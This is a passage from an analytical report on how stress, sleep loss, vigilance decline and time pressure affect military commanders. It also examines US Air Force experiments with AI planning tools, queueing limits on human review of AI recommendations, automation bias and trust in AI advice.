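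The positive result in the last row is also uncertain. It would mean that stress makes a commander better at not pressing a button out of habit. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a commentary with the same title as the original paper, argued that Shields and colleagues had put many tests of inhibition in the wrong categories. For example, Dang would count the forward span task, in which people repeat a list in order, as a test of working memory. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the categories followed earlier research and that the literature gives little support to Dang's alternative. If the categories are wrong, stress may not improve people's ability to hold back, or harm their concentration, in the way the table suggests. The overall result for working memory depends less on this dispute.

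Arnsten says people who felt in control of a stressful situation often showed no impairment, even when their control was an illusion. According to *Loss of Prefrontal Cortical Higher Cognition with Uncontrollable Stress*, a controllable stressor doesn't trigger dopamine release in the prefrontal cortex. This would help commanders, who can at least take some action.

In *(Lack of) Effects of noradrenergic stimulation on human working memory performance*, Wanke, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested both ideas on 121 healthy people. Participants took either a placebo or one of two doses of yohimbine, a drug that raises noradrenaline activity. One group could then learn to avoid electric shocks by pressing the right key, a second got the same shocks whatever they did, and a third got none. Everyone did a memory task before and afterwards, deciding whether each number on a screen matched the one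 a set number of places earlier.

Neither the drug nor the lack of control changed performance. The null result for the drug is surprising because, on Arnsten's account, yohimbine should impair performance in two ways, by raising noradrenaline and by blocking the receptors through which moderate noradrenaline helps. The experiment doesn't show that stress is harmless, because the shocks were only "unpleasant, but not yet painful", each of the nine combinations had about 13 people, and the task used numbers, whereas the monkey experiments used positions. Still, it shows that nobody should predict a commander's performance from noradrenaline alone.

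Age also complicates this research, most of which used young adults. *Acute stress impacts reaction times in older but not in young adults* reports an effect of stress only in the older group. Senior commanders are probably between the two groups in age.

### Tired people don't know how tired they are

The evidence on sleep loss is stronger. Researchers have replicated its effects on performance many times, according to *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*. A study by Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, is especially useful for planning duty rosters. They randomly assigned healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks, and in a parallel experiment kept others awake for three nights. The 48 participants were aged 21 to 38 and stayed in a laboratory under continuous monitoring.

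In the four- and six-hour groups, performance on every task deteriorated as the days went by. Sleeping six hours a night or less eventually impaired performance as much as up to two nights without sleep. Lapses of attention rose almost linearly with the total time people spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who sleeps six hours is awake for 18, which exceeds that threshold by 2.2 hours a day, or about 30 hours over two weeks. With four hours' sleep, the two-week total is about 58 hours.

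Participants largely failed to notice their own decline. They rated themselves sleepier at first, but the ratings then rose only slightly while their performance kept getting worse. The ratings also didn't clearly distinguish people on four hours of sleep from those on six. In *Neurobehavioral performance in young adults living on a 28-h day*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2009) found that over six weeks participants got better at adding numbers and worse at a reaction test, but believed they were improving at both. A commander who asks a watch officer whether they are all right to carry on may therefore get an honest answer that doesn't show whether the officer is fit to continue.

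Some people also cope with sleep loss much better than others. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences*, found that a person's vulnerability to it was stable, like a trait, and that previous sleep didn't explain it. On a bad roster, one officer may therefore be nearly fine while another is barely functioning, and the average effect may not show the difference.

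The effects of small differences in sleep can take more than a week to appear. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compared five hours of sleep opportunity with six and a half. Both groups worsened at the same rate in the first week. In the second week, lapses built up more than twice as fast as in the first for the five-hour group, while the rate hardly changed for the other group. A commander who judged a five-hour roster by its first week would greatly underestimate how fast lapses build up in the second.

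The same pattern appears among military personnel, although the evidence is weaker. In *Neural indicators of sleep loss and sleep propensity in male military trainees*, trainees slept 7.4 hours a night in an ordinary week and 5.4 in a "live-in" week, when they reacted more slowly and had more lapses. Other things may also have changed between those weeks.

The effects on judgement are less clear. Many of these results come from a test in which people press a button as soon as a signal appears, and a lapse usually means taking more than half a second to respond. A delay that short wouldn't matter to an officer with a week to decide, but the test also shows how often attention drops out, which can cause an officer to miss a change on a display. On decision-making itself, *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* describes earlier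 research in which sleep loss harmed people's ability to weigh risks and rewards, though it doesn't affect every kind of thinking equally. As its title indicates, a short sleep afterwards repaired only part of the damage.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Even rested people can get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signs of submarines. He had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps for two hours and report each time it made a double jump. They missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists still disagree about whether sustained watching uses up mental resources or monotony lets the mind wander.

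Lack of sleep may make performance decline sooner. In *Chronic short sleep duration lengthens reaction time*, people who habitually slept too little were slower than people who slept enough after only five minutes of work, though they had no more lapses. Because the researchers compared existing habits, something else about the short sleepers could explain the difference.

Control rooms are the nearest civilian match to a satellite operations centre. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, a study of nuclear power plant operators, says the risk of fatigue rises markedly after six hours of continuous work and that long periods of heavy duty make operators less sensitive to abnormal signals. This is useful for planning shifts, but it doesn't measure how many signals operators miss.

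Mackworth's volunteers saw dozens of double jumps in a session, whereas a satellite crew might wait years for a hostile approach, which should make vigilance harder. But his volunteers had nothing to help them, while an operations centre has alarms and usually several people on duty. His half-hour result suggests that attention can fade early in a shift, but it doesn't reliably predict when that will happen in a particular centre.

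### The field and the console

Military researchers have mostly studied people whose work is physically hard. In a study published in 2005, US Army researcher Harris Lieberman and colleagues tested 31 soldiers from an elite unit during a 53-hour exercise. The soldiers endured heat, slept about three hours, and had too little food and water. Their vigilance, reaction time, memory and reasoning all became much worse. Because the soldiers faced all these conditions at once, the researchers couldn't tell how much each one contributed to the decline.

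The review *Understanding stressors in combination* cites a survival-training study in which lack of sleep impaired thinking more than lack of food did, though lack of food can still impair task-switching and the ability to hold back a response. Sleep loss appears to be the greater concern for space commanders, who can eat at their desks but may well be short of sleep.

They are under much less physical strain in other respects. In *Strategic resilience in an adaptive SERE & H.E.A.T. course*, six people on a military survival course reached maximum heart rates of between 135 and 172 beats a minute while trying to escape from a simulated enemy. They also said that lack of sleep made decisions harder. Console work doesn't involve that kind of physical exertion, and a space commander's stress is more likely to come from responsibility, ambiguity and superiors who want an answer. The public speaking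 task that many laboratories use may resemble this kind of stress more closely than a survival course does.

Mental load can also rise without much bodily stress. *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments*, a study with control rooms in mind, found that complex conditions affected mental load, mood and performance but not physiological stress. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* describes a simulator experiment in which 14 experienced F-16 pilots reported more mental effort as the mission went on. Measures of brain activity, heart rate and skin response explained only 2.2 per cent of the variation in their reports. A commander who looks calm and has a normal pulse may still be close to overload.

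The same review warns of attentional tunnelling: as pilots tire, they may protect their main task by neglecting peripheral ones. In a command centre, checking the AI's output can easily become one of those neglected tasks.

Team performance can suffer too. *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* cites simulations with US Air Force crews who care for critically ill patients in flight. During crises, the crews often had more to do than they could manage, and at those times they tended to communicate less well and give worse care. These crews may resemble a command staff more than the soldiers in the exercises do, because the crews' work relies on thinking and talking. But this is only an association, and the hardest cases probably cause both the overload and the bad results.

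### Less time, fewer cues

Time pressure can change a decision even if the person is calm and rested. Suppose a commander has three courses of action and wants to examine five things about each, such as fuel, legality and the likely response. At 20 seconds per check, all 15 take five minutes. With two minutes, the commander can make only six. The commander could examine the first option fully and check one thing about the second, or compare all three options on the two most important points.

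The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson found in experiments published in 1988 that people under time pressure work faster, look at less of the information and, when time is very short, switch to comparing options on a few important points. The researchers' computer simulations suggested that this can be sensible, because finishing a simple method often works better than abandoning a thorough one halfway. The danger is that people may not check the most important point.

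Stress can also make people decide too early, even without a deadline. In a 1987 experiment by Giora Keinan, people threatened with electric shocks had no time limit but tended to answer before they had looked at all the alternatives, and they looked at them in a less orderly way. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* describes a later meta-analysis, which found that stress harmed decisions mainly when seeking rewards and taking risks was the wrong choice. One proposed explanation was again that stressed people choose unsystematically, without considering every option.

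Gary Klein's research supports a much more favourable view of fast decisions. In the 1980s he interviewed experienced fireground commanders and found that they seldom compared options. They recognised a situation as a familiar type, thought of an action that usually worked, imagined carrying it out and went ahead unless they saw a problem. If they did, they changed the action or considered another. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. It needs little time or working memory, so a commander who uses it isn't necessarily cutting corners by not comparing alternatives.

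Good intuition depends on the right experience, however. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long been more sceptical of expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that people can develop trustworthy intuition only where events follow regular patterns and feedback lets them learn those patterns. Firefighters soon see whether the water is working. A satellite operator could learn to recognise a failing thruster in much the same way. Operators get far less feedback on their judgements of hostile intent, because the other side may never reveal what it was doing.

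Training has a similar limit. Arnsten's account suggests that well-rehearsed actions survive stress, so it makes sense to practise emergency procedures until they are automatic. But D'Urso and Giosafatto point out that people carrying out a learned sequence find it hard to notice when the incoming information changes. A jamming drill works well when the problem is jamming, but it could make operators slower to discover that the problem is actually a broken antenna.

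### Why the inverted U isn't a law

Many people summarise all this with a curve shaped like an upside-down U, in which performance improves with stress up to a point and then falls. It is usually called the Yerkes-Dodson law, after an experiment that Robert Yerkes and John Dodson published in 1908. Mice learned to choose between two boxes and got electric shocks for mistakes. The mice learned fastest with medium-strength shocks when the boxes were hard to tell apart, but stronger shocks worked better when the choice was easy. Later writers replaced the shocks with arousal or stress, and the mice's learning with human performance in general.

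The idea is partly true. A drowsy officer will probably do better after a mild jolt, and Arnsten describes curves of this shape for noradrenaline and dopamine. But those curves relate the amount of each chemical to working memory, and Wanke and colleagues found no sign that raising noradrenaline changed working memory in people.

A single curve also can't describe results that go in different directions. In the analysis by Shields and colleagues, the same kind of stress made people worse at ignoring distractions and apparently better at holding back a response. The horizontal axis also has no agreed scale. If a commander does well in a crisis, the stress can be called ideal, and if the commander does badly, it can be called too high. Because the curve can be made to fit either result afterwards, it can't be used to decide in advance when to relieve the commander.

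The table sorts the main effects by strength of evidence. "Well established" refers to people in general, since even those effects have rarely been tested directly in commanders.

| Status | Effect | Basis or main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Well established | People can hold only a few separate items in mind | Cowan and Oberauer; the exact number remains in dispute |
| Well established | Repeated short sleep damages attention, and people underestimate the damage | Van Dongen and colleagues; Lee and colleagues |
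| Well established | Detection of rare signals falls during a long watch | Mackworth and later research; the timing depends on the task |
| Well established | Acute stress somewhat reduces working memory, mainly under high load | Shields and colleagues |
| Disputed | Acute stress makes people slower to drop an old rule | Six studies, with contrary evidence on task-switching |
| Disputed | Acute stress helps people hold back a habitual response | Dang rejects the sorting of the tests |
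| Disputed | Stress does harm mainly when people lack control | Arnsten supports it; Wanke and colleagues found no effect |
| Disputed | One inverted-U curve links stress to performance | Different abilities respond differently, and stress has no common scale |
| Untested in commanders | More lapses on a reaction test mean worse command decisions | The tests measure attention, not the quality of a decision |
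| Untested in commanders | Time pressure makes space commanders stop checking too early | The evidence comes from other people and other tasks |
| Untested in commanders | Experienced space commanders can recognise hostile intent reliably | Klein studied people who got quick feedback |

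## Does AI lower the decision load or change its kind?

Shields and colleagues found that acute stress harms working memory mainly when people have a lot to remember. Software that leaves a commander with less to remember should therefore help most in an emergency. In US Air Force experiments since 2025, AI tools have produced options far faster than people can. But somebody still has to judge those options, and the Air Force has published no figures on how demanding this work is.

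### The Air Force planning experiments

The Air Force's main event series is DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each two-week event in Las Vegas, companies and a team of military programmers write software for one part of an air battle manager's job. Air battle managers direct aircraft and other forces from a control centre, so their work is closer than a pilot's to the work on a space command's watch floor.

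DASH 1, in April 2025, covered deciding what to do about an object, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Crews worked through a combat scenario unaided and then similar ones with the new tools. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* reports that decision time fell seven-fold and that the software made about as many errors as people did. Because the crews used the tools second, practice may explain some of the gain.

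DASH 2, that summer, focused on choosing a weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software took less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human teams. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The department said the software was about as accurate as people, but it also described a case in which only 70 per cent of recommendations were valid. That rate would mean 90 invalid options in a set of 300, though a single adjustment would have raised the valid share above 90 per cent.

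Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs DASH, gave reporters a more modest comparison. The software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was about 400 times as fast per course of action. Claude added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

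In DASH 3, held in autumn 2025, the tools had to produce whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools were up to 90 per cent faster than people, who typically took about 19 minutes, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of people's plans.

That comparison sets the best of seven teams' tools against human results overall. Picking the best tool after seeing the results overstates how good that tool is. Suppose all seven tools really produced viable plans 80 per cent of the time, and judges rated 30 plans from each. Luck alone would put the top score near 90 per cent. Luck would not explain the gap between 48 and 97 per cent, but a commander who must choose a tool before seeing the results should expect less than 97 per cent.

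Col. John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put people under pressure, giving them unfamiliar problems and an hour to solve them. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The best tool's developers had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form their software could use, so some of the tool's advantage came from human work done before the timed exercise began. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

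The experiment still gives a good reason to want such tools. People and software received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including statistics on missiles and jammers. Under pressure, people often forgot or misremembered this material, while the best tools retained all of it. Research on working memory would predict these lapses, and software can help with them even if a person writes the plan.

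The Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH) followed in May 2026 and was the first of these experiments to include Space Force personnel as operators. It also linked software from three companies in one workflow. The first company's software identified what could be done about an object, the second's matched forces to the task, and the third's built the courses of action. Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team could now complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier, the U.S. Space Force reported.

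Sochia's account is encouraging, but it comes from one officer, whose team had practised for a week. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that data analysis was still under way, though the early trends resembled those of the previous experiments. Joining the tools can also let errors accumulate across steps, which tests of a single function would miss. Three steps that are each right 90 per cent of the time will all be right only 73 per cent of the time, if errors occur independently and no step corrects an earlier one.

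A Space Force officer then led the crew in another DASH in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes a Space Force participant, Maj. Erik Murdock, calling the services' decision-making challenges "identical". That is too strong, since even Ohlund told DefenseScoop that air and space operations have different timelines and distances. A commander with 17 minutes before a hostile satellite arrives has less time than people typically needed to write a plan in DASH 3. Faster planning could decide the outcome in that case, but it would make little difference to a routine collision warning.

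Almost all of these results come from Air Force press releases or from officers who run the programme. Henley's article on DASH 3 does not give the number of plans or explain how the judges defined "viable". The problems were also scripted. The organisers knew what information the crews would need and gave it to them, whereas a commander watching a foreign satellite may not know which facts are missing.

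### The missing workload figures

The 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how military people work, could fill part of this gap. The U.S. Department of War says the wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork during DASH 2. A photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes specialists analysing operator workload data in Las Vegas on 22 July 2026. Elizabeth Frost, who led that DASH for the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Henley that a well-designed human-machine team can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". But no published account of DASH or MASH includes a workload score.

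Frost may be right, but crews can fill the freed capacity with more work. Sochia's crew used the time it saved to do more taskings, and the organisers chose to publicise that result.

A British experiment measured workload, with discouraging results. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, asked ten people to protect a simulated industrial site using a drone, a patrol boat, guards and an emergency vehicle. Each person did an easy version, with five consecutive threats, and a hard version, with 14 that could overlap. They did each version with and without an AI assistant that suggested the next step and answered questions.

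In the hard version, people investigated 83.6 per cent of the threats without the assistant but only 67.1 per cent with it, or about two fewer of the 14. The share they fully resolved hardly changed, at 42.1 per cent without it and 41.4 per cent with it. People spent about a fifth of their viewing time reading the assistant's output, which left correspondingly less for watching the simulation. Most of its suggestions looked credible to the researchers, so bad advice is probably not the main reason people investigated fewer threats.

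Participants also rated their workload from 0 to 100. With the assistant, the average rose from 38.6 to 50.9 in the easy version and from 65.9 to 70.7 in the hard one, although the designers had hoped the assistant would reduce workload. The sample was so small that these overall increases could be due to chance, but the increase in time pressure was statistically significant.

All ten participants worked for CAE, the defence company that built the assistant, and none reported military experience. They were new to the whole system, and Price and colleagues admit that the text was dense and the display unrefined. The task may also have been too simple to need advice. A trained crew with a better display might well benefit from the assistant. Still, the experiment shows that advice takes attention even when people ask few questions about it. In a space operations centre, operators might have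 to divert that attention from the tracking display.

### From writing plans to judging them

In *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude described to The War Zone one kind of mistake in DASH 2. The software might pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. The plan would look sensible to anyone who didn't consider how the forecast weather would affect that sensor.

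A space plan could contain the same sort of error. Software might propose watching the approaching foreign satellite with an optical telescope at an hour when the satellite will be in Earth's shadow. The telescope would be suitable and the pointing angles correct, but the satellite would have no sunlight to reflect. An officer building the plan by hand would probably have to look up the lighting conditions, whereas one reading a finished plan has to realise that they are worth checking.

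DASH 3 did not settle whether the tools had overcome this weakness. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, or invented information, but a plan can omit the effect of cloud on a sensor without inventing anything.

Checking also reduces the software's speed advantage. If a person needs one minute to check each of the ten options the software generated in DASH 2, generating and checking them takes just over ten minutes, or about one minute per option. People took a little over five minutes per option, so the advantage drops from 400-fold to about five-fold. If a proper check takes five minutes, the advantage almost disappears. This comparison slightly understates the software's advantage because human plans need checking too, as the 48 per cent in DASH 3 shows,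 although people do some of that checking while they write.

One DASH 3 participant, First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, said that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Such outputs are a real help to an officer who would otherwise start from scratch, but the missing 20 per cent is not labelled. To find it, the officer may need most of the knowledge needed to write the plan, and has to apply that knowledge to reasoning that is not their own.

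Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who was responsible for the Air Force's command and control programmes, suggested keeping early uses narrow so that operators still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). This is sensible, but it limits the benefit, because the software is most useful when there are too many combinations for a person to work through, and that is also when the person's intuition is weakest. Joining three tools, as in MASH, makes it even harder to trace a recommendation back to the facts behind it.

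Ohlund expects people to do less of the preparation for decisions over time. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he describes a human on the loop as someone who makes final decisions after the computer has made all the recommendations and triaged, prioritised and sequenced them. By the more common definition, that person is still in the loop but has less control. Software that sorts the recommendations also determines which ones a busy commander will never reach.

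### One reviewer and a growing queue

Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts DASH, told SIGNAL Media that the crews were seeing a great many available decisions, arriving "faster and faster". Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, roughly describes how this affects the person who must approve them.

Suppose one watch officer checks the software's recommendations one at a time and needs 8 minutes for each on average. The numbers are invented. The officer can finish 7.5 items an hour, and the average time from an item's arrival to the officer's decision is

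T = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of items the officer can finish in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. If 6 arrive, they take up 80 per cent of the officer's capacity, and T is 1/1.5 of an hour, or 40 minutes. If 7 arrive, T is 1/0.5, or two hours. One extra item an hour triples the delay, because the officer can't save the idle minutes from a quiet spell for use in a busy one. Of those two hours, the item spends 112 minutes waiting and 8 under review.

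| Items arriving per hour | Average review | Share of capacity used | Average time to a decision, waiting included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 minutes | 67% | 24 minutes |
| 6 | 8 minutes | 80% | 40 minutes |
| 7 | 8 minutes | 93% | 120 minutes |
| 12 | 4 minutes | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 30 | 8 minutes | 400% | No stable average; the backlog grows by 22.5 items an hour |
| 30 | 1.9 minutes | 95% | 38 minutes |

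At 30 items an hour, the officer must average 2 minutes or less per review to keep up. An officer who spent 8 minutes on each would end an eight-hour shift with 180 items unchecked. Few commanders would tolerate that, so the officer would probably shorten the reviews, as the experiments by Payne, Bettman and Johnson suggest.

The row with 12 items shows how AI could speed up decisions without making the officer less busy. If a better display halves the review time while the software doubles the number of recommendations, each decision comes sooner but the officer still works 80 per cent of the time. The load falls only if review time shrinks by a larger factor than the number of items grows. Sochia's five or six taskings an hour leave roughly ten minutes for each, where his crew used to have most of an hour. Whether ten minutes is enough depends on how much of the original hour the crew spent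 gathering data rather than thinking.

The formula assumes that items arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and that the officer takes them in order and drops none. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly 8 minutes, the 40-minute average would fall to 24 minutes and the two-hour average to 64. These are long-run averages, so a shift that began with an empty queue would have shorter delays, especially in the two-hour case.

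Other assumptions make the results too favourable. The formula assumes an officer who never gets tired or interrupted, and it does not account for the bursts of warnings an attack would probably produce. A real officer would take urgent items first, which shortens the wait for those items but lengthens it for the rest. This works only if a person or software has correctly judged which items are urgent.

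### How many satellites can one person supervise?

The same reasoning applies to Whitworth's question of whether one Guardian could review 10, 20 or 1,000 objects. In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed "fan-out" as a measure of how many robots one person can run at once. A common form of the calculation is

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Here, interaction time (IT) is how long a person must attend to one system to get it working acceptably. Neglect time (NT) is how long the system then keeps working acceptably by itself. If a satellite needs 10 minutes of attention and then runs for 50 without any, the operator can serve five more like it in that time, for a total of six.

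This assumes perfect timing, with each satellite needing help just as the operator finishes with the last. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, and her colleagues therefore added waiting time, WT:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A satellite may wait because the operator is busy with another one, has not noticed the problem, or needs time to understand the situation. With an average wait of 15 minutes, the same operator can supervise only three satellites (50 / 25 + 1 = 3). The correction is hard to use for planning because the wait depends on how many satellites the operator has. A command would have to measure the wait in exercises or estimate it with a simulation.

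Published limits on how many spacecraft one person can control are much less reliable than the formulas make them look. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft* suggests that a person can handle 16 craft when the task is simply to choose destinations, seven when it is moderately complex, and four when the craft are complex and differ from one another. The paper is a literature review about fleets that might accompany astronauts to the outer solar system decades from now. It found no peer-reviewed articles on piloting several spacecraft in the major journals of the previous 30 years, and its limits come from research on air traffic control, drones and cruise missiles.

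The drone research does show that performance can fall before an operator reaches such a limit. In one simulation that the paper describes, pilots could fly two aircraft but found only 79 per cent of unexpected targets, down from 92 per cent with one. The paper also says that performance in supervisory work tends to fall once people are busy about 70 per cent of the time. In the queue above, that would mean giving the officer about five items an hour rather than the theoretical maximum of 7.5.

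Fan-out also depends on what counts as attention. An operator who approves each satellite's plan after a one-minute glance has an interaction time of one minute, and the simple formula then gives a fan-out of 51. The calculation can show how many satellites a person can keep running, but not how many they can properly check.

### When the software fails

An officer who supervises software may eventually have to do the job without it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes this harder. Designers automate the parts they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch for failures. The operator then gets less practice at the task but has to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the task demands the most skill.

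Bainbridge noticed that operators of industrial plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A commander who takes over from failed software during a hostile approach may not have 15 minutes. She also pointed out a problem with asking people to check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, the person can't repeat its reasoning in time and can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable.

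Human-factors researchers call this being "out of the loop". The person loses situation awareness, which means understanding what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, software that recommends answers from stored rules. When the system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide for themselves. The researchers thought awareness had most likely fallen because people were receiving information passively instead of working with it. Moving from writing plans to judging them carries the same risk.

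Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis of how automation's effects change as it takes on more of a task. More automation generally improved performance and lowered workload while it worked, but when it failed, people who had relied on more of it generally performed worse and had poorer situation awareness. The harm was most likely once the automation helped people choose actions as well as analyse information.

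Space commands are now buying both software that helps with analysis, such as displays that label objects in orbit, and software that helps with the choice, such as tools that recommend courses of action. On this evidence, the second kind could make ordinary shifts easier and rare failures worse. But the result is an average across experiments on other tasks, and a well-designed planning tool might avoid some of the harm by showing how it reached its recommendation.

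DASH and MASH tested only half of this trade-off. None of the published accounts describes a trial in which the tools failed and the crew had to continue without them. Suppose software saves 15 minutes on each of 99 decisions, then fails on the hundredth and adds an hour. It saves nearly 24 hours overall, so its average would look excellent, but the hour's delay could matter more than all the time saved if the hundredth decision was about a missile.

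Skills can also fade over months or years, and thinking skills may fade before manual ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to fly by hand was mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Those tasks are more like a space commander's job than hand-flying is.

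A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland suggests that AI assistance can have a similar effect within months. After four clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, doctors working without it found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. If the effect is real, it occurred in experienced specialists who were still doing the procedure regularly.

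Air battle managers who try these tools today learned to plan without them, so they can compare the software's answer with the plan they would have made. Bainbridge warned that the next generation of operators may not have that experience. A Guardian who joins after the software is in routine use could spend years approving courses of action without having to write one.

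## Do people under load trust AI advice too much or too little?

Someone who approves courses of action without having written any can accept bad advice (automation bias) or reject good advice (algorithm aversion). A commander who rejected everything would never accept bad advice but would lose all the good advice, so the rate of one error is hard to interpret without the rate of the other. To avoid both errors, people have to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance.

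Load could weaken people's ability to tell good advice from bad. It could also make them more inclined to accept all advice or to ignore it all, without changing how well they judge the cases they do look at.

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

The most direct military evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, chosen to match the cadets in age and university education.

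Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. A guide showed the three features to compare: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds they could see enough to answer correctly, but in some of the harder ones, one of the three features was completely hidden.

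Participants gave a first answer, then usually received advice they could follow or ignore. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check it against the guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
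|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Classed as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled rate of following wrong advice, wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two rates for wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9 per cent is 20 out of all 516 trials, but the AI was right in about half of those, so nobody could follow wrong advice in that half. Twenty out of roughly 258 wrong-advice trials is 7.8 per cent. The modelled figure of 8.3 per cent also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and people's background in AI and beliefs about it. The plausible range is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

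The 44 per cent is harder to believe. If the AI's advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected right advice nearly nine times out of ten. But cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, so most of them presumably had the right answer before the AI gave it. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switch their answer, and the totals suggest that they counted people who agreed with the AI from the start as rejecting its advice.

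If so, the 44 per cent doesn't measure algorithm aversion, and the paper's finding that aversion was much more common than automation bias may come from its counting method. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The civilians' practice scores also complicate the comparison. They got only 52 per cent right on a two-way choice, barely better than chance, so many of them had little reason to defend their first answer. If people were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong advice would have contradicted a right first answer in about 199 cadet trials and 414 civilian ones. Cadets would have given up the right answer in about 10 per cent of those trials, and civilians in about 35 per cent. That makes the cadets look even better by comparison, but some of their advantage could be skill at recognising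 aircraft. A gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, while civilians switched about as often under either description. The paper treats the cadets' response as a sign of better calibration. Relying more on a tested system is sensible, but the "tested" adviser in this experiment was wrong as often as the other one. A test record describes a system's accuracy only in the cases tested, and an unexplained manoeuvre by a foreign satellite may not resemble any of them.

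The study can't establish that a West Point education produced these results. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when chatbots were far more common. The researchers argue that this matters little because recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, but willingness to overrule an AI might. In addition, 72 per cent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

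The experiment has further limits as evidence about space commanders. It couldn't detect errors of omission, because the AI never stayed silent when it should have raised an alarm. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so fatigue was not a factor. None of the cadets was an experienced commander. Every scored round had a time limit, so there were no untimed rounds for comparison. The cadets also had a guide for identifying the aircraft, but no such guide exists for hostile intent.

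### What officers and space operators say

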